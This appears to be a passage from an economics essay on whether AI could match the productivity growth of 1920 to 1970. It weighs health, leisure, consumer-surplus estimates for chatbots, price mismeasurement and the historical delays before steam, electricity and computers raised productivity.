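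The tripling depends heavily on the dollar value placed on preventing a death. Nordhaus cites a survey in which serious estimates run from $0.6 million to $13.5 million, and the health gain is proportional to the value chosen. At the lowest value, the gain for 1925 to 1950 would shrink from about 4 per cent a year to less than 1 per cent.

Output per hour grew slowly before 1920, but death rates were already falling fast. With health included, living standards grew by 4.3 to 5.2 per cent a year from 1900 to 1925, faster than the 3.6 to 4.0 per cent a year from 1975 to 1995.

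### Shorter hours and a wider index

Crafts also put a value on shorter working hours. He multiplied the fall in hours of paid work per person by 0.7 (labour's share) times GDP per hour and added the result to income at the end of the period. Gordon reports that this raised growth further in 1929–1950.

Applying the formula to Gordon's figures for 1920 to 1970 closes most of the gap between growth in output per hour and growth in output per person. Hours per person fell by about a sixth over that period. The free time gained was worth about 14 per cent of 1970 output per person, which adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth.

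Crafts calls the method conservative because it assumes an hour of leisure was no more enjoyable in 1950, with a radio and electric light, than in 1929. But it can overstate the gain, because it treats every hour away from paid work as welcome. If AI put people out of work, the method would count their unemployment as leisure and most of their lost pay as a gain from AI.

A more general approach comes from Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, who combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one number. They work out how much consumption in a reference country would leave someone as well off as living in the country being compared. In *Beyond GDP?*, Western Europe comes out considerably closer to American living standards than GDP suggests, because the measure takes in more than income. The same method can compare two dates, and for small changes it comes to roughly this:

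*growth in welfare = growth in consumption + V × growth in life expectancy + gain from more leisure − loss from more inequality*

V is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Based on Nordhaus's figures, it is about 4.5 if future years count as much as present ones, and higher if they count for less. Life expectancy rose by 0.47 per cent a year between 1870 and 1970, so with V at 4.5, longer life added about 2.1 percentage points a year to welfare growth. That is just below the low end of the 2.2 to 3.0 per cent that Nordhaus found for 1900 to 1995.

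The formula needs only a few statistics, so economists can use it for any period with decent records, including the AI years. It also subtracts for inequality, which matters if AI's gains go mainly to people at the top.

Gordon's benchmark is American, but Britain shows a similar pattern. Scientia's *Health and Wealth in the 20th Century* describes work by the economic historian Daniel Gallardo Albarrán, who found that British life expectancy rose by 16 years between 1913 and 1950 while annual working time fell by almost 200 hours. Welfare grew almost three times as fast as income per person.

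### Housework and comfort

GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, so it also leaves out any time that piped water, gas stoves and washing machines saved. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), Valerie Ramey used old time-use studies and found that women of prime working age did only about six hours a week less housework in 1965 than in 1900. Their weekly hours fell by about another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the century. Averaged over the whole population, time spent on housework rose slightly.

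Bresnahan and Gordon's explanation is that a washing machine cuts the work needed to clean a shirt, so families wash shirts more often and expect cleaner clothes. If they are right, households took much of the gain as cleaner clothes, better meals and warmer rooms instead of free time. Those benefits are real, but it would be wrong to count them as hours saved. Ramey's figures also weaken Crafts's allowance for shorter hours, since men spent part of the time freed from paid work on housework.

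Comfort is harder to value because people's tastes changed along with the inventions. Walter Oi, another contributor to the 1996 volume, studied air conditioning. It was patented in 1906 and reached cinemas in 1922, but households bought it in large numbers only in the 1950s. It helped people sleep better and have fewer allergies, and Oi argues that it also helped wages and productivity in the South catch up with the North. GDP therefore included part of the benefit. But families who shut their windows also stopped sitting on the porch and talking to their neighbours. Someone in 1900 might have minded that loss more than someone today does, so valuing the inventions by present-day tastes makes them look better than they would have seemed at the time.

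### How much clean water contributed

Gordon lists clean running water among the most important benefits that GDP missed. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005) that filtering and chlorinating city water explained nearly half of the fall in deaths in major American cities in the early twentieth century and about three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths.

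D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees reached a very different result in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They studied 25 cities between 1900 and 1940 and also looked at sewage treatment and milk purity rules. They concluded that none of the measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality.

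If they are right, something else saved most of those lives. Joel Mokyr and Rebecca Stein, also in the 1996 volume, argue that much of the fall in mortality in the four decades before the First World War came from the germ theory of disease. Once households understood how infection spread, they bought more soap, took more care over infants' food and changed their habits. English soap consumption per person rose even as soap became more expensive.

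The disagreement affects how much of the health gain to credit to the great inventions, but not the size of the gain. Nordhaus did not divide the gain among causes either, and he suspected that most of the major medical discoveries early in the century came from Europe. The whole fall in mortality is the right benchmark for comparing one era with another, but it is too high for comparing AI with electricity, engines and plumbing, which account for only part of it.

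### Whether GDP missed more before 1970

Gordon claims that GDP understated progress more before 1970 than after. Nordhaus's estimates for health support this, but they place the drop in unmeasured gains nearer 1950. Longer life added the equivalent of 2.3 to 4.2 per cent of consumption a year in the first half of the twentieth century, and 1.6 to 2.6 per cent from 1950 to 1995. Counting health also makes the slowdown of the 1970s larger. Between 1950–1975 and 1975–1995, consumption growth fell by 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.6 to 1.0 points with health included.

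Nordhaus's assumption that the value of a statistical life is a constant multiple of consumption shifts this result in Gordon's favour. Nordhaus suspected that people had become willing to pay a larger share of their income for safety as they grew richer, which would make the early gains smaller and the later ones larger. Giving less weight to the very young and the old has the opposite effect, leaving the gains before 1950 almost unchanged and reducing the later ones by 10 to 20 per cent.

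Gordon points out that statisticians began to adjust new car prices carefully for quality after the war, and later did the same for computers. Medicine is the main exception. A study Nordhaus cites estimated that the true price of treating a heart attack rose about 5.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the corresponding part of the CPI. So the overstatement of inflation probably shrank after 1970, but it remained large in medicine, which made up 15 per cent of consumer spending by 1998.

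The gains that GDP misses are too small to explain the slowdown in growth. *Whither Economic Growth?* (Crafts 2017) compared American GDP with the level it would have reached on earlier trends, and found a shortfall at least 20 times as large as most estimates of the benefits that national accounts miss.

### The corrected benchmark

By Nordhaus's figures, consumption grew by an average of about 2.1 per cent a year between 1925 and 1975, and health gains were worth another 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year. To match that period, an AI era would need combined gains of 4.6 to 5.4 per cent a year. If life expectancy kept improving as it did from 1975 to 1995, consumption per person would need to grow by 3.0 to 3.4 per cent a year. If life expectancy stopped rising, consumption growth would have to supply the whole amount. Correcting price indexes would raise the required rate further, by an amount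 nobody has measured well.

Health is also where AI could add the most. Nordhaus estimates that an extra year of life for the average person is worth about 16 per cent of annual consumption, so one extra year per decade adds about 1.6 per cent a year. Raising growth in output per hour by 1.2 points, from its 1970–2014 average to its 1920–1970 average, would be worth about as much as nine extra months of life per decade. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2005) similarly values future progress against particular diseases by what people would pay for it.

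These sums treat a year of illness as equal to a year of good health. Hickson (2012) criticised Nordhaus and Dan Usher, the economist who pioneered this kind of adjustment, for valuing mortality alone. The omission may not matter much for the twentieth century, since Nordhaus cites estimates that including illness would add only about 5 per cent to the health gain. It could matter more for AI. A treatment for dementia might extend life only slightly but give patients many more years in good health, and almost none of that benefit would be counted by a method based on death rates.

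## Counting the gains from AI and digital services that GDP misses now

GDP still leaves out much of what people gain from new technology, including AI, which most users get for free. In a March 2026 survey of American users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, three-quarters had no paid subscription (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*). Economists can estimate those users' gains only roughly, and a forecaster who adds them to today's growth also has to ask what the same method would have added before 1970.

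### Why a free service adds little to GDP

GDP adds up goods and services at their market prices. By design, it excludes consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. When a service is free, all of its value to users is surplus. Statisticians count the advertising that pays for a service like Facebook, but they treat it as an input to whatever the advertisers sell. They treat broadcast television the same way.

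GDP can fall when people are no worse off. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone with a built-in camera. Spending drops by $200, and so does GDP, unless statisticians adjust for the new phone being better. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this example. The same thing happens when a student replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot.

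Whether GDP is wrong to omit these gains depends on the question. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, point out that using Facebook or YouTube mainly takes the user's own time. People combine that time with an internet connection to produce something for themselves, much as a parent uses an afternoon and a football to play with a child. GDP leaves out home production of this kind. A free chatbot used at home can therefore make people better off without making American firms more productive. That gain belongs in a measure of living standards rather than in output per hour.

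### Paying people to give up a service

Free services have no price to indicate how much users value them, so Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Felix Eggers of Copenhagen Business School offer people money to give up a service. In 2016 and 2017 they recruited 2,885 American Facebook users and offered each a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off the site for a month. Participants knew the researchers would carry out one in every 200 choices, paying those who had accepted the offer and checking for 30 days that they stayed off. Anyone who exaggerated how much they valued Facebook therefore risked losing a payment they would have been glad to take.

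The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for the month, while more than a fifth of the sample valued it at over $1,000. Other researchers have also used real stakes. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to give up Facebook, and the winners had to give it up.

GDP-B is a version of GDP that uses these valuations to include the benefits of new and free goods. The simplest way to calculate it is:

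*total income = GDP + (yearly value per user × number of users)*

Economists then adjust total income for inflation as usual. The median user valued Facebook at $42.17 a month, or $506 a year, and it had 202 million American users in 2017. That adds $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so it added nothing that year. Over the 14 years, the gain raises growth by 0.05 percentage points a year.

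A second version of GDP-B also requires guessing the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, which adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. That estimate leaves out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers, and including them raises the price to $8,126 and more than triples the contribution to growth. A more cautious rule of thumb gives a price of $780 and a contribution of about 0.01 points.

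The method is weaker still when respondents don't have to act on their answers. In another study by the same three economists, according to MIT Sloan, the median user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the search engine figure hard to believe. Some respondents may have been thinking of their salaries, since many jobs are impossible without a search engine.

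Small stakes also cause trouble because researchers have to convert the value of a month into the value of a year. Answers to hypothetical questions about Facebook suggested that a year was worth only about ten times as much as a month. For AI, the 2026 paper suggests the multiple could be more than twelve, since people may find a long time without it harder to work around.

### What generative AI is worth to its users

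Collis and Brynjolfsson published their first estimate for AI in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their finding that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from it in the United States. Collis explains in a presentation that he calculated the $97 billion by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month over 12 months.

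For the 2026 paper, the team asked 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. These choices were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access. David Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper, has since added a third survey on a web page with the same title, *What is generative AI worth?* Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58 per cent in a year. Users valued the tools slightly less in July than in March, so all the growth since March came from new users.

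The last column of the table shows shares of 2024 GDP, which was about $29.3 trillion. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), another blog post, from Sex, Drugs and Economics, compared the first estimate with the same figure. The shares for the later estimates would be slightly smaller against today's larger economy.

| Date | Mean value per user per month | Median value | Users | Surplus per year | Share of 2024 GDP |
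|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | – | 82 million | $97 billion | 0.33% |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion | 0.59% |
| July 2026 | Slightly below March | – | – | $183 billion | 0.62% |

Most of this value comes from a minority of users. In the figures Collis presented, 44 per cent of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1, while 28 per cent would have refused $150 and 12 per cent would have refused $400. The mean value of $98 is the area under the curve of these answers, and about half of it comes from the stretch between $150 and $400. The $97 billion estimate therefore depends heavily on the answers that roughly a quarter of users gave about hypothetical payments.

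The Facebook calculation used the median so that extreme answers would not dominate. Using the median for AI cuts the March 2026 surplus from $172 billion to about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a national total, because a total has to include the people who value a service most, but it is also more distorted if those people exaggerate. Comparing a mean-based surplus for AI with a median-based one for Facebook also makes AI look far more valuable simply because the averages differ.

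Some of the other errors make the estimates too low. The team counts only users aged 18 to 64 and caps each valuation at $500, although 12 per cent of the March 2026 sample refused that sum. Respondents may also have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other software.

Work use, by contrast, probably leads to overstating the gains that GDP misses. Almost half of the users surveyed in March 2026 used AI for their jobs, and they valued it more than other users did. If AI helps an accountant serve more clients, GDP already includes the extra fees, so adding the full value the accountant places on AI to GDP would count part of the gain twice.

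Growth depends on how much the surplus rises, not on its level. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it rose by $67 billion, or about 0.23 per cent of GDP. With medians, the rise from July 2025 to March 2026 was only about $12 billion, or 0.04 per cent. So, on a generous estimate, chatbots added a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in living standards. Longer life was worth roughly ten times as much per year to Americans between 1925 and 1975.

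### Pricing a product that keeps changing

Paid AI raises a different problem, because statisticians have to divide spending by a price deflator to measure how much more of it people are buying. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month in two successive years, but the company switches to a better model in the second. An index of subscription prices would not change, so each subscriber would appear to be buying the same amount of AI as before. An index of the cost of a fixed task, such as translating a page, might fall by half, which would double the measured amount. Even that index would leave out tasks that the old model could not do at any price.

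Statisticians often handle changing products through hedonic adjustment. They use data on many products to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or screen size, and then remove the value of any added features from the price change. This works well when the list of features is stable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began adjusting smartphone prices this way only in January 2018, because the features that mattered kept changing. AI models are harder to adjust for because a new model may differ from the old one mainly in which tasks it can finish, and nobody sells those abilities separately.

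Official price indexes seem to miss much of the fall in the cost of computing. Coyle (2024) cites two studies that estimate this cost from engineering data and take account of developments in AI. In their estimates, it fell substantially faster than any official price index. But the studies estimate only the cost of a calculation, and a good price index for AI would also have to capture how much more useful the result has become.

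How much an error in measuring AI prices affects GDP depends on who buys the AI. Byrne and colleagues note that official figures understated how fast microprocessor prices fell, but this barely affected GDP because most chips go into other products and GDP counts only the final product. AI that a law firm buys by the query is likewise an input to legal services. If statisticians get its price wrong, they will credit some of the AI industry's productivity growth to lawyers, or the reverse, but GDP will still be right as long as they measure legal services correctly.

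The price error does reach GDP when households are the buyers, but their spending is still small. The 2026 paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which would be only 0.05 per cent of American GDP even if Americans had paid all of it. If the true price halved every year while the official index stayed flat, official figures would understate growth by less than 0.05 percentage points a year. If spending reached 1 per cent of GDP, the same error would hide about 0.7 points a year, more than half of the gap between productivity growth before and after 1970.

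The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for GDP, makes AI a distinct asset, and countries will adopt it over several years. Diane Coyle had hoped for more, and called the change "very incremental" in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that AI's effects will be hard to see in current statistics, even if they are large. The gaps they list include AI services that firms buy from abroad and improvements in quality. AI also changes how firms organise their work, which official data record poorly. Corrado (2025), reviewing *Making AI Count*, adds that statisticians need figures for each business function and should record data as an asset.

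### Missing digital gains and the slowdown after 2004

Economists have already debated whether uncounted digital gains were hiding faster growth. American output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, while smartphones and social networks were spreading. Several economists suggested that the slowdown was largely a result of mismeasurement.

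*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) calculates how much value GDP would have to miss for the slowdown to be an illusion. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. To explain that gap, the average American would have needed $8,400 of uncounted value in 2015 that did not exist in 2004. Survey respondents' hypothetical values for search engines and email would cover that sum three times over, but Americans already had both in 2004. Digital maps are a harder case for Syverson because they mostly arrived later, and their hypothetical value of $3,648 a year is a large part of $8,400. Much therefore depends on whether to believe hypothetical answers, since respondents give up nothing when they answer.

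Syverson's other evidence does not rely on such answers. Dozens of countries had a slowdown, and it was no larger in those that produced or used more digital technology. The most generous published estimate of what people gained from the internet, which put a high value on their time online, came to less than a third of the missing output. If the companies that make and service digital technology had produced all the missing output, their output per hour would have had to rise by 363 per cent in 11 years.

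Syverson also checked whether companies were paying staff to make things they then gave away. That would make national income exceed national product, and income did exceed product after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from high profits while labour income fell.

Byrne and colleagues found a good deal of mismeasurement, but it distorted growth more before 2004 than after. Official indexes understated the fall in computer prices in both periods, but the United States made more of its own computers before 2004, so the error understated American output by more then. Correcting this and several other errors made the slowdown in output per hour slightly worse. They also cited an estimate that free digital services added the equivalent of 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2002 and 2011,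 but they left this gain out of productivity because it came from people's own time.

Brynjolfsson accepts much of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), he, Rock and Syverson concluded that mismeasurement was not a substantial explanation for the productivity slowdown, and noted that GDP must have missed many benefits of earlier technologies too. GDP-B and Syverson's tests are compatible, because a large uncounted gain changes the growth rate only if it is growing faster than the uncounted gains of earlier years.

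### Whether the argument carries over to AI

The uncounted gains from free chatbots are so far too small to support the claim that AI has already brought back the pace of 1920 to 1970 and that the statistics are missing it. Growth would have to be about 1.2 points a year faster than its 1970–2014 average, which in today's economy means roughly $350 billion of new uncounted output every year. The chatbot surplus grew by $67 billion in its latest year, even with mean valuations. As a share of the economy, that is a little less than free internet services added from 2002 to 2011, so it is weak evidence that GDP is missing more now than it did then.

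The argument is less secure for AI that firms use at work. Mismeasurement mattered less after 2004 partly because American hardware production had shrunk, whereas American companies make the leading AI models. AI may also improve services such as medicine, whose output statisticians already measure badly, and GDP would then miss gains within the market economy itself. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), which summarises Coyle and Poquiz's work, sensibly concludes that gaps in measurement do not mean that there are no output gains, but do weaken inferences from a short run of data. A few years of ordinary productivity growth would therefore provide little evidence about AI's effects, while a decade of it would be much harder to attribute to mismeasurement.

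### Correct both eras or neither

Like chatbots today, television in the 1950s gave people benefits that GDP missed, because viewers paid nothing per programme and GDP recorded only the advertising. Nobody ran a choice experiment on television at the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *GDP-B* that they cannot correct for such omissions, because they have no estimates of how much people valued the arrival of radio or television. Adding the chatbot surplus to today's growth and comparing the total with the benchmark of 2.82 per cent a year therefore credits AI with a kind of gain that the benchmark leaves out.

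A fair comparison corrects the figures for both eras or for neither. Published growth in output per hour in the AI era should be compared with the published 2.82 per cent for the earlier era. An AI figure that includes the value of longer life should be compared with the 4.6 to 5.4 per cent a year that consumption and health together contributed between 1925 and 1975.

If an estimate of AI's gains includes the surplus from new goods, the estimate for the past should include it too. The best allowance available for the past is Bresnahan and Gordon's guess that price indexes overstated inflation by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. Estimates for the digital era are not obviously larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain from better smartphones at about 0.63 points a year, based on a Dutch laboratory study of how much people wanted to be paid to give up their phone cameras, and a generous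 figure for chatbots is about 0.2. If a gain has no matching correction for 1920 to 1970, forecasters should leave it out of the AI figure as well.

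## Allowing for the delay between an invention and its effect on productivity

A fair count of a technology's gains has to allow for its age. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2026 the public had been using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, for about four years. The first power station opened in 1882, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1920. A small effect from AI today could therefore mean that the technology is weak or only that it is new. The history of past technologies can help forecasters decide how long to wait before judging, but the answer depends heavily on which technology they use and when they start counting.

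### How economists date the effect

Economists measure one technology's contribution by applying growth accounting to the machines that embody it:

*contribution = (the machines' share of national income × growth in machines per worker) + (the industry's share of output × its TFP growth) + spillovers*

Here "the industry" means the one that makes the machines or supplies their power. Spillovers are the gains that users get beyond the normal return on the machines, for example by rearranging a factory around them.

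A technology can spread quickly for decades before it adds much to productivity growth, because the formula weights its growth by its share of national income. From 1800 to 1830, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. But income from steam engines was only about 0.4 per cent of national income, so the extra engines added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

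These figures measure what a technology contributed, which is usually more than the economy would have lost without it. If James Watt had not improved the steam engine, British mills would have used more waterwheels. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower.

The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of work by Nicholas Crafts, gives three reasons for the delay: the technology improves gradually, its price falls gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. These reasons differed in importance for steam, electricity and computers, which matters when deciding which of these technologies is the best guide to AI.

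### Steam in Britain

Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, counting both stationary engines and railways.

| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
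| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam did almost nothing for productivity during what most people call the industrial revolution. It did not supply as much power as water until 1830, and mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power in 1870.

The steam engine's effect on productivity was delayed mainly because early engines were expensive to run. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines became practical in mills only after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870. A mid-century high-pressure engine burned 5 pounds of coal to do the same work as a Watt engine burning 12.5 pounds.

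Crafts puts the delay for steam at about 80 years. The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates steam's peak effect on productivity to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The estimates leave out spillovers, but Crafts thinks including them would strengthen the pattern, since the most likely ones came after 1850, when better engines let manufacturers build larger factories in larger towns.

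### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Electricity was slow to raise productivity largely because of how factories were built and run. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned the machines through shafts and belts. Many manufacturers first used electricity as a cheaper way to drive the same shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the large gains came later, when managers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand where the shafts ran, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work, which made efficient assembly lines possible.

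The new layout took up to thirty years to become common, though it seems obvious now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several explanations, including that electric power was at first only slightly better than steam, and that manufacturers would have had to give up much of what they knew about running the old kind of plant. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919.

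The gains then arrived quickly. Crafts (2001, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*) reports that TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent in 1919–29. David and Gavin Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth rose more in those that had adopted individual motors more widely. Their result implies that the motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. Manufacturing was roughly 30 per cent of the economy, so this is equivalent to about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy.

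Electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in 1919–29, counting the productivity gains in factories that used it in a new way. Without those gains, the figure is about 0.3, no more than electricity had been adding before the First World War. Very little of the gain in the 1920s came from the firms that made motors or sold power.

The 0.7 points are the least certain part of the estimate. Industries that installed individual motors may also have been modernising in other ways, and comparing industries cannot fully separate the effect of the motors from that of the other changes. Like Bakker and colleagues' estimate of spillovers, the figure is based on evidence from manufacturing. Crafts assumed there were no spillovers elsewhere, which may be too cautious, since offices and shops also rearranged their work.

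### Computers and the boom of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. At the time, computers were only just becoming a large part of the economy. Their share of US business equipment doubled over a decade and levelled off at about 5 per cent in the late 1980s.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed to growth in output per hour. Their figures, as Crafts presents them, are 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.36 per cent a year in the first period to 2.43 per cent in the last. That increase of 1.07 points is close to the 1.11-point rise in the contribution from information technology.

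Part of the measured difference between computers and earlier technologies comes from better statistics. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raised the computer figures by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year. Without it, computers before 1995 look about as important as electricity was in 1899–1929, and far more important than steam ever was. He concludes that the real puzzle was why economists expected so much of computers so soon.

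Reorganisation also mattered when firms adopted information technology. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found only small productivity gains in the year after a firm invested, but the gains grew over longer periods and peaked after about seven years. Firms that installed large business-planning systems usually spent several times as much on redesigning their work and training staff as on the hardware and software.

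Whole industries took longer than single firms. Online shopping made up only 0.2 per cent of American retail sales in 1999, near the height of the boom in internet shares, and nearly 10 per cent about two decades later. In the meantime, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retailing more than the internet did.

### Where to start the clock

| Technology | Starting date | Strongest period | Contribution then (points a year) | Delay |
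|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 80–100 years |
| Electricity, US | First power station, 1882 | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | About 40 years |
| Computers, US | Transistor, 1947 | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | About 50 years |
| Computers, US | Mass-market personal computer, 1981 | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | About 15 years |

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes this history as a sign that societies have become better at using new technology, and expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier inventions did. That may be right, but the table supports it only weakly. The delay for computers looks much shorter than for electricity if it is counted from the personal computer, but longer if it is counted from the transistor. The delay shown for electricity could also be too short, because Crafts's estimates stop in 1929. TFP in the private economy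 grew fastest in 1960–73, about 80 years after the first power station, and the great inventions may have been part of the reason.

Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI's effect on productivity would be strongest around 2037 if it follows the personal computer and around 2062 if it follows electricity. Counting from the advances in neural networks in 2012, the dates would be around 2027 and 2052. The bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson ends in 2029, so on most of these timetables Gordon could win it even if AI eventually raised productivity as much as electricity did.

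A technology's effect on productivity can also come in waves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared growth in American output per hour since 1970 with growth from 1890 to 1940. Both periods began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of fast growth and then a slowdown. In the earlier period, growth then rose again to 2.7 per cent a year in 1933–40, and they suggest that AI could bring a similar second wave. But part of that rise was recovery from the Depression, so it is a poor model for what AI might do.

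Since 1948, growth in output per hour over one ten-year period has explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in growth over the next. Slow productivity growth before AI is therefore no reason to expect slow growth once AI is in use.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can distort productivity figures as well as delay the real gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls below its true path and later rises above it. Chad Syverson explains the mechanism in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation. If a company pays staff to put up an office building, the accounts record the building as output. If it pays the same staff to redesign its work around AI, the accounts record their hours and pay but usually no output, although the redesign will also be useful for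 years. Economists call such assets intangible capital.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of services a year. To adopt AI, it takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its procedures and train everyone else. Their work that year is worth the $1 million of services they would otherwise have produced. The next year all 100 serve customers, and the new procedures raise the firm's output by 15 per cent.

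| | Before | Reorganisation year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Unrecorded investment | – | $1.0 million | – |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per worker with the investment counted | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

The accounts show productivity falling by 10 per cent and then jumping by 28 per cent. It actually stayed level and then rose by 15 per cent. The measured growth in output per worker over the two years is correct, and only its timing is wrong.

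TFP is still mismeasured after the dip. The new procedures are now an asset, like a machine, and help to produce the $11.5 million. Suppose this asset must earn $200,000 a year to cover its wear and a normal return. That is 2 per cent of the firm's original output, so the true rise in TFP is about 13 per cent. The accounts show 15 per cent because they include the asset's output but leave the asset out of the firm's inputs.

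In a whole economy firms reorganise at different times, and the error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast unrecorded investment is rising as a share of output. If it stays at 3 per cent of output, measured output per hour is always 3 per cent too low, but its growth rate is correct. If it rises from 1 to 3 per cent over ten years, measured growth is too low by about 0.2 points a year. Growth was 1.2 points a year slower in 1970–2014 than in 1920–70. To hide a gap that large for a decade, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 12 percentage points of output. In today's American economy, that is roughly an extra $3.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade.

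### How large the distortion has been

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated the intangible investment that accompanied research, software and computer hardware. Their corrected level of American TFP is 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The effect was large for software, smaller for hardware, and small but growing for AI. The version published in 2021 kept the 15.9 per cent figure.

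A gap of 15.9 per cent is large, but it built up slowly. Between 2004 and 2017 it widened by about 0.3 points a year, while growth in output per hour had dropped by about 1.5 points after the boom. If the official figures had been right until 2004, the correction would explain at most a fifth of the slowdown. But the gap was already 11.3 per cent by then. If that earlier gap took less than about 34 years to build up, the correction adds more to annual growth before 2004 than after, which makes the slowdown slightly larger.

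The software result also shows that the upward part of the J can take a long time to arrive. The official figures overstate TFP growth only once the stock of intangible capital grows more slowly than output. Firms have kept buying new software and reorganising around it for decades, and the official TFP level was still falling further behind in 2017. Syverson says that the period of understatement can last well beyond a decade.

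Share prices offer one way to estimate intangible capital. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of a firm's computer equipment was associated with about $10 of stock-market value, which they took as a sign of large unrecorded assets. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes, and both are high for companies linked to AI. Economists using this method today could mistake a stock-market bubble for evidence of reorganisation.

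There is still little direct evidence of this delay for AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, cites Census Bureau data showing that most early users of AI in industry had disruption at first and improvement later. The paper places software development at the bottom of a similar J-curve, because firms have adopted the tools faster than the habits of specifying and checking work that make the tools reliable.

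Syverson adds that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. He is right, but this means people can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure unless they also have to show that firms are spending heavily on reorganisation. He thinks it is too early to say whether the faster growth since mid-2022 is the curve turning upwards.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

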